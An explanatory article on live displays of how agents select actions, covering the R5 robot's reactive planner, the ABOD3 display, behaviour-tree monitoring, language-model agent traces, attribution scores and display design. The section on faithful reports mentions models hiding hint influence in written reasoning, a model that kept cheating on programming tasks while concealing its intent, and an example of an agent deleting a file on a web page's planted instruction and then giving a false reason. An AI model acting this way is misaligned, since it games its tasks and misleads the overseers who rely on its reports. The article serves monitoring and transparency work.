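# Live inspection of how intelligent agents choose their actions, on screens and in augmented reality

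## What a live view of an agent's decisions is, and who needs one

A live view is a display that shows which action a robot or software agent is selecting as it runs, and which conditions led to that selection. Researchers at the University of Bath built one in the 2010s for a small robot, R5. They also published the robot's plan, its control software and their experiments with it, so R5 is unusually easy to study.

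R5 is a low-cost robot on tracks. It has infrared sensors at its corners, a multicoloured headlight, and a moving head that carries an ultrasonic range finder and a heat sensor. It is designed to search a space for people, as might be needed after a building collapse or in a commercial cold store. Someone who watches it for a few minutes sees it roll forward, stop, turn, flash its lights and sometimes go dark, but can't tell why from the movements alone. R5 may be standing still because it is saving its battery, because its motors are drawing too much current, or because it has paused to scan ahead. Onlookers guess at the reasons, and one thought it was making a 3D map of the area.

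### How an agent settles what to do next

Action selection is the process by which an agent decides, moment by moment, what to do next. Wortham, who designed R5, frames the problem as how an agent makes that decision given a set of goals and a set of sensory inputs. In *A Role for Action Selection in Consciousness*, Wortham and Bryson (2016) trace the idea to Niko Tinbergen and other early ethologists, who watched gulls and other animals in the wild. On their account, an animal's reactions depend on its built-in drives and internal state as well as on what it senses.

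From the 1950s to the 1980s, robot builders mostly had their robots sense the world, build a model of it and make a plan before moving. *Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019), a paper on R5's planner, gives two reasons why this approach failed outside the laboratory. A robot has to move about before it can sense most of its surroundings, and the surroundings may change faster than it can replan. Rodney Brooks then built robots that kept almost no internal model and responded immediately to what they sensed, but these could not keep to a goal or carry out a long sequence of actions.

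A reactive plan is a stored set of prioritised goals and conditions that the agent rechecks continually, so that a more urgent goal can interrupt a lesser one. A two-line plan might read: "If the motor current is too high, stop and call for help. Otherwise, roam." Each top-level goal is called a drive, and the sensed condition that allows it to run is its releaser.

Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson write a drive as D = [π, ρ, α, A, v], where π is the priority, ρ the releaser, α the part of the plan that the drive starts, A the link to the root of the plan, and v a limit on how often the drive may run. On every plan cycle, the planner looks for the highest-priority drive whose releaser holds, and only one drive can be active in a cycle. R5 generally ran at eight cycles a second in their experiments. The α of a drive can be a single action, a fixed sequence of actions, or a smaller prioritised plan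 whose steps have their own preconditions and a maximum number of retries. A slow action, such as a turn, immediately returns the status "in progress", so the planner can keep checking everything else.

Behaviour trees do a similar job with a different structure. Computer game developers devised them for non-player characters, and roboticists adopted them later. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes how the root sends out a signal, called a tick, at a given frequency. Each node that receives a tick returns success, failure or running. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right until one returns failure or running. A fallback node does the same until one returns success or running. For example, a tree could make a robot search for a ball that is not in view, and approach the ball if it is in view but not close.

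In their worked example, a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when someone takes the ball and puts it on the floor. The ball is still in view, but the condition "ball close" now fails, so the ticks reach the action "approach ball" instead of "approach bin". *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) calls this reactivity, the ability to stop an action before it completes and switch to a more urgent one. R5's planner borrows some ideas from behaviour trees, but it ranks its drives by a priority value that can change during a run, whereas a classical tree relies on the order of its branches. Behaviour trees are also still used on much larger machines. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, uses one for humanoids that open doors and sort balls, and lists observability and debuggability among the properties such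 a system should have.

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model for the next step and carries it out with tools. Each query contains the task, the history so far and a list of available tools. The model's response either completes the task or names a tool and its inputs. If it names a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and queries the model again. For example, if a user wants to know when the library opens on Sunday, the model's first response could be a call to a web search. The program runs the search and returns the results to the model, and the next response contains the opening time.

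This loop has no equivalent of a drive or a releaser unless a programmer adds one. How it ranks goals depends on both the wording of the instructions and the trained model, and the basic loop does not regularly check for something more urgent.

Some agents have no plan to read. A learned policy is typically a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands, and nobody wrote down its goals and conditions. Wortham and Bryson wrote in 2016 that people can follow changes to a plan that a person designed, whereas neural networks are opaque. Researchers can analyse a network from outside, but a display cannot simply highlight the active goal, because the network has no list of goals. People can read a language-model agent's queries, answers and tool calls, but the step from query to answer happens inside a neural network.

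### R5's plan, and one interruption

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, give R5's plan as six drives, with the highest priority first.

| Drive | Releaser | What R5 then does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An obstacle is close, and R5 is not in the middle of confirming a human | Shuts down for a fixed interval to save battery |
| Protect Motors | The current to the drive motors reaches a threshold | Stops, signals for help and waits |
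| Moving So Look | R5 is moving and its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | R5 has travelled a certain distance since it last confirmed a human, an obstacle is within a certain distance ahead, and the heat sensor responds | Moves and shows coloured lights, to get the person to walk about in front of the sensor |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up infrared light reflected from a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns to the less blocked side |
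| Roam | R5 is not sleeping | Drives around, steering and changing speed according to the ultrasonic readings |

Sleep is not always at the top, because its priority starts very low and climbs steadily until the drive has run and completed. An animal's hunger similarly comes to outweigh its other concerns the longer it goes without food. So early in a run, R5 will pass a wall that would later prompt it to sleep. The nearby-obstacle condition is for safety, since people could trip over a robot asleep in the middle of an open floor.

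Suppose that R5 is roaming and its ultrasonic sweep misses a chair leg. On one cycle, Sleep's priority is still low, the motor current is normal, the head is scanning, and neither the heat sensor nor the corner sensors have detected anything, so the planner runs Roam. An eighth of a second later, a corner sensor detects reflected light. This satisfies the releaser of Emergency Avoid, a drive that outranks Roam, so R5 begins to reverse even though Roam has not finished.

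While R5 backs away and turns, the planner keeps checking the higher-priority drives. If the tracks jam and the motor current passes its threshold, Protect Motors takes over. Otherwise, the turn ends, the corner sensors read clear and Roam is again the highest-priority drive whose releaser holds. The planner has stored the point Roam had reached, so it checks that the conditions there are still valid and continues from that point.

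All this looks like ordinary steering to a person beside the pen, because Roam also makes R5 turn away from obstacles. But on ABOD3, the screen display the Bath group used with R5, the highlighting moves from one drive to the other.

The plan also produces behaviour that looks inconsistent from outside. A person who stands close in front of R5 can satisfy the releasers of both Detect Human and Emergency Avoid. Detect Human ranks higher, so the robot starts its routine with the lights. If the same person steps in front again a moment later, R5 may back away instead because it has not yet travelled far enough since it last confirmed a human, a reason nobody could work out by watching the lights.

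### Four meanings of transparency

Calls for robots to be "transparent" can mean several things, and not all of them require a live view. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) distinguish four meanings in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*.

One kind of openness is the absence of deception. The Principles of Robotics, which a British research council published in 2011, rule out deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and add that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". A manual on a website could satisfy that wording, but the user would have to find, read and understand it. Even this modest openness may make some robots less effective. Theodorou and colleagues give the example of companion robots for children, which may work better the more the child trusts them, but do not say how to resolve the trade-off.

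Transparency can also mean telling people how reliable a system is and in which circumstances it is prone to error. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who received extra feedback about a system's failures became better at judging when to rely on it. Transparency can also mean that a robot raises an alert when it detects that it is acting abnormally, as in a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds.

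Theodorou and colleagues settle on the remaining meaning, the continuous, real-time exposure of ordinary decision making. They object to relying on alerts mainly because a robot may not recognise its own misbehaviour, so the alert may only replace one black box with another. R5's heat sensor, for example, cannot tell a person from an animal. If a dog wanders into the pen, R5 can complete every step of its plan successfully and wrongly confirm a human. No abnormal behaviour would trigger an alert, but someone who saw the dog while the display showed Detect Human as active would spot the mistake at once.

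Theodorou and colleagues concede that misbehaviour is often easier to recognise than to diagnose. A robot that predicts its own sensor readings can detect a failed prediction without any information about the cause. Alerts are therefore worth having, and their final definition includes them: a user should be able to get accurate information about the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs and reliability, and about any unexpected events. The case against relying on alerts alone seems right, but it doesn't address the fact that somebody has to be watching the live view to notice the dog.

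### Who needs to see the decisions

A developer wants to know why the agent acted as it did, given the plan or instructions the developer wrote. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham point out that robots can be hard to understand even for the people who build them. A developer wants to follow the agent from one action to the next, as a programmer steps through code, and to see which sensor reading triggered each action. For a language-model agent, the equivalent of the sensor reading is the exact text of the query that came before a tool call.

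An operator is responsible for the agent while it works and has to judge whether to step in. Theodorou and colleagues describe a robot that provides health-care support to the elderly. Patients who are afraid of it may refuse to use it and miss their treatment, and patients who trust it too much may keep using it after it has broken down. Both mistakes come from misjudging what the robot can do at that moment.

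Bystanders never chose to deal with the agent and have had no training. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson designed their experiments around such unplanned encounters, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked at people working with a robot. A bystander needs a working mental model of what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Software agents have bystanders too, such as a person who receives an email that an agent wrote, and these people usually have no display to look at.

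An accident investigator works after the run is over and needs to know what the agent sensed and selected in the minutes before the harm. Theodorou and colleagues imagine a military system that mistakes a civilian building for a terrorist hideout and acts on the mistake. Somebody then has to establish whether the sensors, the decision making or the user's trust in them was at fault. The researchers add that accountability must include correcting the error and using it to prevent others, as well as assigning blame. None of this is possible unless someone kept the trace, the time-stamped record of the agent's inputs, decisions and actions.

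### A live view, a log and an explanation on request

A live view and a log can draw on the same data but differ in when a person sees it. R5 sends out a real-time trace of its internal processing and state, which Wortham calls a "transparency feed" in *Using Other Minds*. A server writes the feed to disk, and the display can show either the stored file or the feed as it comes in.

Developers of reactive plans used to depend on logs. With the older plan editor that Theodorou and colleagues describe, a developer saved the plan, loaded it into the planner, ran it, usually studied the log files, and then corrected the plan in the editor. A complex agent required many rounds of this. Logs work well for investigators and for anyone who wants to compare or count events, but they come too late for an operator who might have stopped the robot. They can also be a poor guide to faults that depend on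 the surroundings. For example, the robot R5 sometimes hit obstacles it should have avoided, and the team traced this to two interacting drives by watching the robot and the live trace together.

When a person asks an agent to explain its actions, a good answer picks out the few elements of its plan that matter. This is useful because a reactive planner may call the elements of its plan thousands of times a minute, far faster than anyone can follow. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson object that systems that explain on request do not suit every circumstance, because generating language takes computing power and a dialogue takes time and attention. A bystander may not realise that they can ask, and someone standing behind a reversing robot has no time to ask.

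The Bath group described transparency as an "always-on" mechanism in *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2016) and as "always-available" in the 2017 article. The dissertation *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens* defines it as the ability to request an accurate interpretation of the agent's status, at any point or over a specific period. A live display, a replayed log or a spoken answer can each meet this definition if it is accurate.

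Language-model agents produce explanations easily, so accuracy is the harder condition for them to meet. When a user asks such an agent why it deleted a file, the model writes a new text, and the reasons in it may not be what caused the deletion. A trace, if the program kept one, records the query that came before the deletion and the tool call that carried it out.

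## Making the agent report its decisions as it takes them

An agent leaves a trace only if a programmer has written code to produce one. How hard that code is to write depends on how the agent makes its decisions. A planner tests its conditions at a few known places in the program, and a programmer can add a report at each of them. A neural network has no such places, so a programmer can record its inputs and outputs and then estimate how they are connected.

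### From R5's planner to a screen

Instinct, the planner on R5, reports its decisions through callbacks. A callback is a function that a programmer passes to another part of the program, which runs it whenever a certain event happens. Five of Instinct's six callbacks report whether a plan element has started to execute, has succeeded, has failed, has hit an error, or is still in progress. The sixth reports the sensor checks that an element makes.

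When Instinct runs on a desktop computer, the callbacks write to a separate file for each simulated robot. On R5, they send lines of text over WiFi to a laptop program called the Instinct Server. The robot's chip has 8 KB of working memory, so Wortham and colleagues identified each plan element by a one-byte number, which limits a plan on R5 to 255 elements. The tool they use to draw the plan exports a separate list of element names, which the server uses to replace the numbers before writing the events to disk. A later version of the library, in the public code repository *Instinct Planner* (Wortham, 2016), can also keep the names in memory.

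When R5 connects, the server automatically sends it the plan and the reporting level for each element, and it can send both again during a run. A designer can therefore turn on full reporting for one troublesome drive and turn it off for the others without touching the robot. The plan can also change partway through a log. Element 12 may refer to a different element after an upload, so anyone who reads the log later needs to know which plan was loaded at the time.

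R5 has a real-time clock. It marks the stream with the experiment's start time and attaches the elapsed time in milliseconds to every event. Wortham and colleagues used these times to line up the trace with video from both ends of the pen and from a camera mounted on the robot.

For the phone display, the server also filters out low-level events and passes the rest to several phones at once. Rotsidis and colleagues recommend keeping the phones on the same network as the server to reduce delay. The output can also be spoken. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, built a system in which a robot called Stretch 3 fetches objects out of the user's sight. It shares the state of its task with a second robot, Pepper, which stays beside the user and speaks the updates.

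### One second of R5's trace, as an illustration

The trace below is invented. It follows R5's published plan, but the times, sensor values, action names and layout are made up. Reporting is turned down for most elements.

| Elapsed time (ms) | Plan element | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61,000 | Moving So Look | Sense | Moving: yes. Head scanning: no |
| 61,001 | Moving So Look | Execution | |
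| 61,003 | Start head scan | Success | |
| 61,125 | Roam | Execution | |
| 61,128 | Drive forward | In progress | |
| 61,250 | Roam | Execution | |
| 61,253 | Drive forward | In progress | |
| 61,375 | Protect Motors | Sense | Motor current: 940. Threshold: 900 |
| 61,376 | Protect Motors | Execution | |
| 61,378 | Stop motors | Success | |
| 61,502 | Signal for help | Success | |
| 61,627 | Wait for assistance | In progress | |
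| 61,752 | Wait for assistance | In progress | |
| 61,877 | Wait for assistance | In progress | |

R5 starts a plan cycle every 125 milliseconds. At 61,000 milliseconds into the run, the robot is moving but its head is still, which releases the drive Moving So Look. The drive starts the head scanning and finishes within the cycle. On the next cycle, the head is already scanning and nothing more urgent applies, so the planner runs Roam. Driving forward takes longer than one cycle, so the action returns "in progress" at 61,128 and again at 61,253.

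At 61,375 the motor current is over its threshold and Protect Motors takes over. The planner stops calling Roam. Roam has not failed, so no "Roam: failure" line appears, and a reader has to infer the interruption from the change of drive.

Protect Motors then stops the motors, signals and waits. These three actions form an action pattern, a fixed sequence, and Instinct ignores sensor input immediately above an action pattern until the sequence completes or one of its actions fails. The drive therefore doesn't end at 61,500, although the current must have fallen once the motors stopped. A reader who didn't know this rule could mistake the last four lines for a fault.

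A developer can't use the shortened trace to explain why R5 did not do something. If a visitor asks why the robot didn't back away at 61,125, the developer needs to see the corner-sensor check that failed on that cycle. The developer needs the outcome of each check as well as the reading, because the same reading can pass on one occasion and fail on another. This happens because Instinct can apply a different margin to a threshold when a more urgent drive has interrupted the current one, to keep the robot from dithering.

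A written description of the plan cannot replace these records. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) gives the condition for Roam as R5 not doing anything else, whereas their 2017 paper gives it as R5 not sleeping. The robot would move the same way under either condition because Roam has the lowest priority. But a display that marked every released drive would keep Roam lit during an avoidance manoeuvre under the 2017 condition and not under the earlier one.

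### Behaviour trees

BehaviorTree.CPP is an open-source C++ library for building behaviour trees, and Groot2 is a program that displays them. *Groot2Publisher* links a running tree to the display and is documented on the site of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of robot software. Whenever a node changes status, the library runs a callback with the time, the node, its previous status and its new one. An action still running after another tick produces no new report, whereas Instinct can report "in progress" on every cycle.

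In the source code (ROS's *groot2_publisher.cpp*), the publisher keeps a table of each node's latest status and sends it when Groot2 requests it, rather than sending each change as it happens. Each node takes three bytes, two for its number and one for its status, so a tree of 200 nodes takes 600 bytes per request. When a node goes idle, the publisher stores the node's previous status, so the display can still mark a node that succeeded a moment ago. Groot2 can also request the whole tree. By default, these requests use network port 1667, and the publisher uses port 1668 to announce that the run has reached a breakpoint.

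A monitor that requests the table ten times a second will probably miss a condition's failure if it lasts only a hundredth of a second. The publisher therefore also has a recording mode, which stores every change in nine bytes: six for the time in microseconds, two for the node and one for the status. It keeps only the latest 1,000 changes and drops older ones without notice, so at 50 changes a second, Groot2 has to collect them at least every 20 seconds to avoid losing any. A developer who wants the whole run can use the file logger in ROS's *t11_groot_howto.cpp*, which saves the tree and all the changes to disk.

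A node's status does not include the reason for it. A developer who sees that "ball close" failed will want the measured distance. In this library, nodes share such values through a common store called the blackboard, and Groot2 can request a copy. It requests the status table separately, so a display that combines the two may show a status beside a value recorded slightly later.

### Language-model agents

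In a language-model agent, an ordinary program sends the queries and runs the tools, so it can record both. The usual format is a trace, a set of nested records called spans. Each span has a name, start and end times, an identifier, and the identifier of the span that contains it. An invented trace for the agent that looks up a library's Sunday opening hours could have four spans.

| Span | Contained in | Time (s) | Main contents |
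|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | None | 0.0 to 4.3 | The user's question and the final answer |
| Model query | Agent run | 0.0 to 1.2 | The query, and a response that requests a web search |
| Tool call | Agent run | 1.2 to 2.7 | The search terms and the results |
| Model query | Agent run | 2.7 to 4.3 | The query with the results added, and a response with the opening time |

The nesting matters more when one agent starts another, because a developer can trace a bad tool call up to the agent that made it, and from there to the query in which the main agent set that task.

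OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software produces as it runs, has conventions for generative AI. They give common names to agent runs, model queries and tool calls, and to details such as the model requested and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in and out, so one display can read traces from agents built with different tools. In 2025 OpenTelemetry still classed these conventions as in development, and that year it renamed the field for the model's provider. A display written for one version may therefore show that field as empty for traces from another. A debugger can also define its own programming interface for agents to report through, as AgentStepper does.

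Under these conventions, recording the text of queries and responses is optional because it can contain private or sensitive information. Without the text, a developer can see that a query took 1.2 seconds and used 900 tokens, but not what led the agent to search. Theodorou and colleagues raise the same problem for robots, arguing that a real-time view of an agent's goals and actions can help people catch someone tampering with it, but that the retrievable data may also attract hackers or end up in user profiles. They advise securing the data and telling users what the system collects. For a language-model agent, that probably means recording the text but restricting who can read it, because a live view without the text does little to explain why the agent acted.

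Standard tracing software also exports a span only after it ends. That suits a log, but a live view would not show a tool call that has hung for ten minutes. The program therefore has to send a separate message when each span starts. It also has to pass the trace identifier to any other program it launches. Otherwise, if the agent runs a script that deletes forty files, the trace will contain the command that started the script but none of the deletions.

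### Learned policies

The program can record a learned policy's sensor readings and the resulting command exactly. Attribution methods then score how much each input changed the output.

The simplest method changes one input at a time and measures the effect. Suppose a robot brakes with strength *F* = min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are two obstacle sensors that read 0 when the way is clear and 1 when something is close. Both now read 1, so the robot brakes at full strength. If we set only *a* to 0, *F* is still 1, so *a* gets a score of zero, and so does *b* by the same test. These scores imply that neither sensor mattered, although the robot would not have braked if both had read 0.

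A method called integrated gradients avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline input, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the effect of each input along the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline and t runs from 0 to 1. When both sensors read 0 at the baseline, the braking increases only over the first half of the path, so each sensor scores 1/2. The scores add up to 1, which is the total change in F.

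But the scores depend on the baseline, which somebody has to choose. If the robot normally drives beside a wall, a = 0.5 and b = 0 might be a more natural baseline. The braking then increases only over the first third of the path, and the scores are 1/6 for a and 1/3 for b. With this baseline b matters twice as much as a, whereas with the earlier one they matter equally, although the policy and the decision are the same. Neither calculation is wrong, because they compare the decision with different alternatives.

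Attribution scores are even less certain for real networks. The altered inputs, such as a camera image with a grey square in it, may be combinations that did not occur in the network's training data, and its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. In 2018 researchers at Google tested several attribution methods for images by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. Some methods produced maps that barely changed, so those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned. A live display should therefore label attribution scores as estimates and state the method and baseline.

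The calculation also takes time. With 50 steps along the path and eight decisions a second, integrated gradients requires 400 extra gradient evaluations every second. A small robot would have to send its readings to a larger computer or calculate scores for only some decisions.

### Data rates, lost messages and clocks

Suppose a reactive planner calls the elements of its plan 3,000 times a minute and reports each call in 40 bytes. It then produces 50 reports, or 2,000 bytes, a second. That adds up to 7.2 MB an hour, which a WiFi link or a laptop's disk can easily handle.

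The robot's processor is a tighter limit. Wortham and colleagues found that R5 could sustain 20 plan cycles a second with every element reporting every event over WiFi, and up to 40 with less monitoring. Full reporting can therefore double the shortest possible cycle from 25 to 50 milliseconds. R5's usual rate leaves 125 milliseconds for each cycle, so this did not matter. On a robot that needed 30 cycles a second, the designer would have to choose which elements should stop reporting. Changing the amount of reporting could then change the robot's timing, which might hide a timing-dependent fault while someone is looking for it.

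Traces of language-model agents grow differently, because each query contains the whole history so far. If every step adds 4 kB of text, saving each query in full takes about 20 MB for a run of 100 steps, since 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 20,200 kB. Saving only the new text at each step takes 400 kB. This is safe as long as the program never shortens or rewrites the history. Many agents shorten it in long runs, and then the developer needs the exact query that the model received.

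R5 sends its reports over TCP, a protocol that resends lost data and delivers everything in order. A weak signal therefore first makes the display lag behind the robot. If the link breaks, the robot has to store its reports. At 2 kB a second, they would fill all 8 KB of R5's memory in about four seconds, even if the plan took up none of it. After that, the program must either wait, which holds up the robot, or discard reports.

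Discarding reports is usually safer for the people around the robot, but it makes the log misleading. If the line for Protect Motors is among those lost, it will look as if the drive never ran. Numbering the reports consecutively reveals such gaps, for example as a jump from 212 to 260. A live display also needs a regular signal that the link is working. Without one, Roam may stay highlighted after the robot has driven out of range. BehaviorTree.CPP's publisher checks the link from the robot's side. If Groot2 makes no request for five seconds, the publisher disables all breakpoints, so that a robot does not stay frozen because a developer closed a laptop.

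Clocks are another source of error. If the rates of the robot's clock and the camera's clock differ by 50 parts per million, a plausible figure for cheap quartz, they drift apart by 3 milliseconds a minute. Over a five-minute video like the one the Bath group made of R5, that is 15 milliseconds, too little to notice. After about 42 minutes the gap reaches 125 milliseconds, a whole plan cycle at R5's usual rate, and the highlighted drive may no longer match the movement on the video. A start time and a count of milliseconds are enough for short experiments. In longer runs, the server should also record when each report arrives and compare the clocks from time to time. This matters even more for recorders built for accident investigators.

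### Whether the report is faithful

A faithful report names the factors that actually produced the decision. Instinct's callbacks do this well because they run inside the code that selects the action. If the trace contains "Protect Motors: execution", the planner ran that drive, and the sense report beside it gives the value the planner used.

However, that value can mislead, as when R5's heat sensor responds to a dog. Every line of the trace is then correct, and a viewer can spot the mistake only by comparing the trace with the scene. "Success" can also mislead, because it is only the value that an action returned. "Drive forward: success" may appear while the tracks are slipping on a wet floor.

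Some decisions also happen below the level of the plan. When Emergency Avoid runs, for example, its code chooses which way to turn. Wortham and colleagues point out that their design method does not put all of an agent's intelligence in the planner, and that sensing and movement can involve complex calculations. A programmer who wants the trace to show why R5 turned left has to add a report inside the turning code.

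Language-model agents do less well on this test. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. But the answer can also depend on parts of the query that the reasoning never mentions.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked each question with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very likely caused the switch, but in most of these cases the written reasoning did not mention the hint. Written reasoning may still be useful on long tasks, where a model may need it more than it did for these short questions.

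Researchers at OpenAI found in the same year that reading a model's reasoning could reveal cheating on programming tasks that was harder to spot from its actions alone. But when they trained a model to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A display that relies on written reasoning can therefore become less dependable when a developer switches to a newer model.

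A live view should keep the model's stated reasons visibly separate from the recorded queries and tool calls. A developer who doubts a reason can test it. Suppose an agent deletes a file and explains that it wanted to free disk space, but the query before the deletion contained a web page with an instruction to delete the file. The developer can run the query with and without the page, preferably many times each, because the same query can produce different responses. If the agent deletes the file in 18 of 20 runs with the page and in 1 of 20 without it, the page was the main cause, even though the agent's explanation didn't mention it.

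## Choosing what to show, in how much detail, and to whom

The designer of a live view has to leave out most of the trace, and what suits the person who wrote the plan may be useless to a visitor. ABOD3, the Bath group's screen display, lets its user choose much of what to show.

### How ABOD3 draws a running plan

ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree, with the drives branching off the root and everything a drive can start below it. During a run, according to *ABOD3* (Theodorou, 2017), an element flashes when the planner calls it, and its glow grows stronger with the number of recent calls. When the calls stop, the element dims over an interval the user sets. The display also shows sensor information and progress towards a goal.

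While R5 roams, for instance, Roam glows strongly because the planner calls it on almost every cycle. Moving So Look may need only one cycle to start the head scanning, so it flashes once and fades.

The user can hide any element and everything below it. Even for a small robot like R5, the text in the full plan is too small to read when the drawing fits on a page. Wortham and colleagues collapsed the lower levels for the video they showed to onlookers, leaving mainly the six drives. A viewer could then see that Emergency Avoid was active, but not whether R5 was reversing or turning. ABOD3 lays out the plan automatically, and the user can drag elements elsewhere. A good arrangement is worth saving because people who use a display regularly tend to learn where to look.

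ABOD3 can also replay a stored trace in step with a video of the robot.

ABOD3's predecessor, ABODE, was only an editor. Designers could draw a plan in it instead of writing the plan in a Lisp-like language, which limited their mistakes to the plan's logic. But they could not watch the plan run, so they had to go through a slow cycle of saving, running, reading the log and correcting. Theodorou and colleagues rebuilt the editor from scratch so that developers could edit a plan and watch it run in the same program. R5's designer, however, used ABOD3 only to display the plan. R5's planner needs a very compact notation, so the designer drew the plan in a general drawing package and exported it.

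Designers of game characters have a similar need. Kleinman, Lynn and colleagues (2023) built a prototype in which people read and edit a character's behaviour through a tree.

### What fading shows and what it hides

If an element fades steadily over two seconds, its brightness *t* seconds after the last call is 1 − *t*/2, ignoring the extra glow for repeated calls. An event that lasts 20 milliseconds would be easy to miss if the element went dark straight away. With the fade, the element is still at half brightness a second later.

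Fading also shows the order of slow changes. In the invented trace of R5 above, the planner last calls Roam at 61,250 milliseconds and starts calling Protect Motors at 61,375. If R5 is still waiting for help at 62,250, Protect Motors is fully lit and Roam is at half brightness, so a viewer can see that Protect Motors replaced Roam about a second ago. Theodorou calls this "abstracted backtracking".

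Fading stops working when the changes are fast. If a planner runs ten cycles a second and switches between two drives on every cycle, it calls each drive every 200 milliseconds. Each drive dims by only a tenth before it lights up again, so both look permanently lit. Since only one drive can be active in any cycle, two steady lights at the top of the tree are a sign that the drives are competing, but the viewer can't tell which drive started the competition or whether they alternate every cycle or in short bursts.

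A shorter fade of 200 milliseconds would bring back the flicker, but it would also make the 20-millisecond event vanish in a fifth of a second. A better solution is probably to keep the long fade and add a timeline with one row for each drive, where the alternation appears as a staggered pattern of blocks.

Slowed replay is another way to recover the order. At a tenth of normal speed, the active drive changes once a second, which is slow enough to follow. The fade must still last two seconds on screen, because if the program slows it too, it takes twenty seconds and both drives look permanently lit again. A five-minute recording takes 50 minutes to replay at this speed, so a developer would normally find the suspicious few seconds at full speed first. In 2017, Theodorou's list of planned features still included fast-forward for recorded logs and breakpoints, which halt a run at a chosen element.

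An operator who may have to stop the robot can't use slowed replay, because a display running at half speed would be 30 seconds behind after a minute. The operator needs a live view that leaves out most of the detail. The developer can have both the live view and the slowed replay.

Language-model agents often take several seconds per step, so their steps are easy to follow, but the query behind a single step may fill many pages. Keeping the current step visible while the person reads an earlier one is more useful than a fading light, which adds little at this pace.

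### Sensor readings, conditions and reasons

Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, describe a 2006 study of robots in an American community hospital. The nurses kept looking for reasons for the robots' behaviour and wondered whether they themselves had done something wrong. They sometimes mistook correct behaviour for an error. A display for these nurses would need to show routine behaviour and the reason for it, as well as faults.

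A display for people without a technical background would not need to show the sensor readings. Theodorou and colleagues start from a 2009 field study by Tullio and colleagues, which found that such people neither understood nor remembered technical inputs of this kind, though they could understand basic ideas of machine learning. Developers do need the readings, to calibrate sensors and trace faults. Theodorou and colleagues caution that other kinds of system need their own studies.

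A designer can often state the cause of an action and leave out numbers the viewer couldn't use. When Protect Motors runs, the developer's screen might show "Motor current: 940. Threshold: 900", while the visitor's screen might show "The motors are straining, so I have stopped".

*Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights* (2022) goes further and leaves out internal state. Its robot spoke only about actions that would immediately change its surroundings, and about high-level behaviour towards nearby objects. The idea came partly from research in which infants copied an action only if the next action depended on it. This seems sensible for a robot that moves objects. It would suit R5 less well, because some of R5's most puzzling behaviour, such as going to sleep, depends on a changing priority that observers can't see.

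Showing people what the robot has perceived helps them spot its mistakes, but they also react to the display. In *Public speech recognition transcripts as a configuring parameter* (2025), a robot's tablet showed the words its speech recognition had produced. One person said "mel", which made sense only as a remark about that word on the tablet, and the robot could not make the connection. The same study raises the question of whether a robot should display how many people it detects and how confident it is about each. A designer who adds such information to a talking robot should expect people to comment on it.

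### How far down the plan to go

Theodorou and colleagues expect the right level of detail to depend on the user, the number of robots and the purpose of the system. They expect developers to want to see individual actions and non-specialists to want an overview, which could be as simple as a completion bar. Between these two levels, a display can show the drives and smaller plans without their actions, or open only one branch. They recommend presets for typical users, which each person can adjust.

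Completion bars suit tasks with a known length. Roam has no end, and the number of steps a language-model agent will take may not be fixed in advance. Stating the current step is better than showing a bar that sits at 90 per cent for ten minutes.

Theodorou and colleagues contrast a robot receptionist with a military robot to show how a robot's purpose affects what it should display. The receptionist's users may prefer a simple summary, whereas they think the military robot should display and record as much as possible because its work is dangerous and a professional is likely to supervise it. Their argument is strong for recording everything but weaker for displaying it all, which conflicts with their own warning that too much information makes a system unusable. A supervisor with a few seconds to intervene has less time to search a crowded screen than a developer at a desk. For dangerous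 work, it is probably better to save a full trace to disk and show the supervisor a short display that they can expand.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping the display short. *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* reports a study that recruited 85 people and excluded those who failed a quality check. In the study's scenarios, a robot folded and moved clothes, sometimes making errors or behaving unexpectedly. Short real-time explanations scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations when the robot changed its plan. So a display might show a short phrase by default and offer more detail when something changes.

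But R5 can change drive several times a second, and a phrase that changed each time would be unreadable. A display for bystanders could leave out housekeeping drives such as Moving So Look and hold each phrase for at least two seconds, unless an urgent drive such as Protect Motors replaces it.

For a language-model agent, the levels of detail might be the overall task, the current part of it, the tool calls, and the full text of each query. An operator would mostly watch the tool calls, particularly those that delete, buy or send something. A developer also needs the full text. If several agents are exchanging messages, even the developer may want a machine-written summary first.

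### One robot or a hundred

In a swarm, many small robots share one goal. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that an overview could display the whole group as one entity, with averages across the robots, and leave each robot's goals and sensor readings for a lower level.

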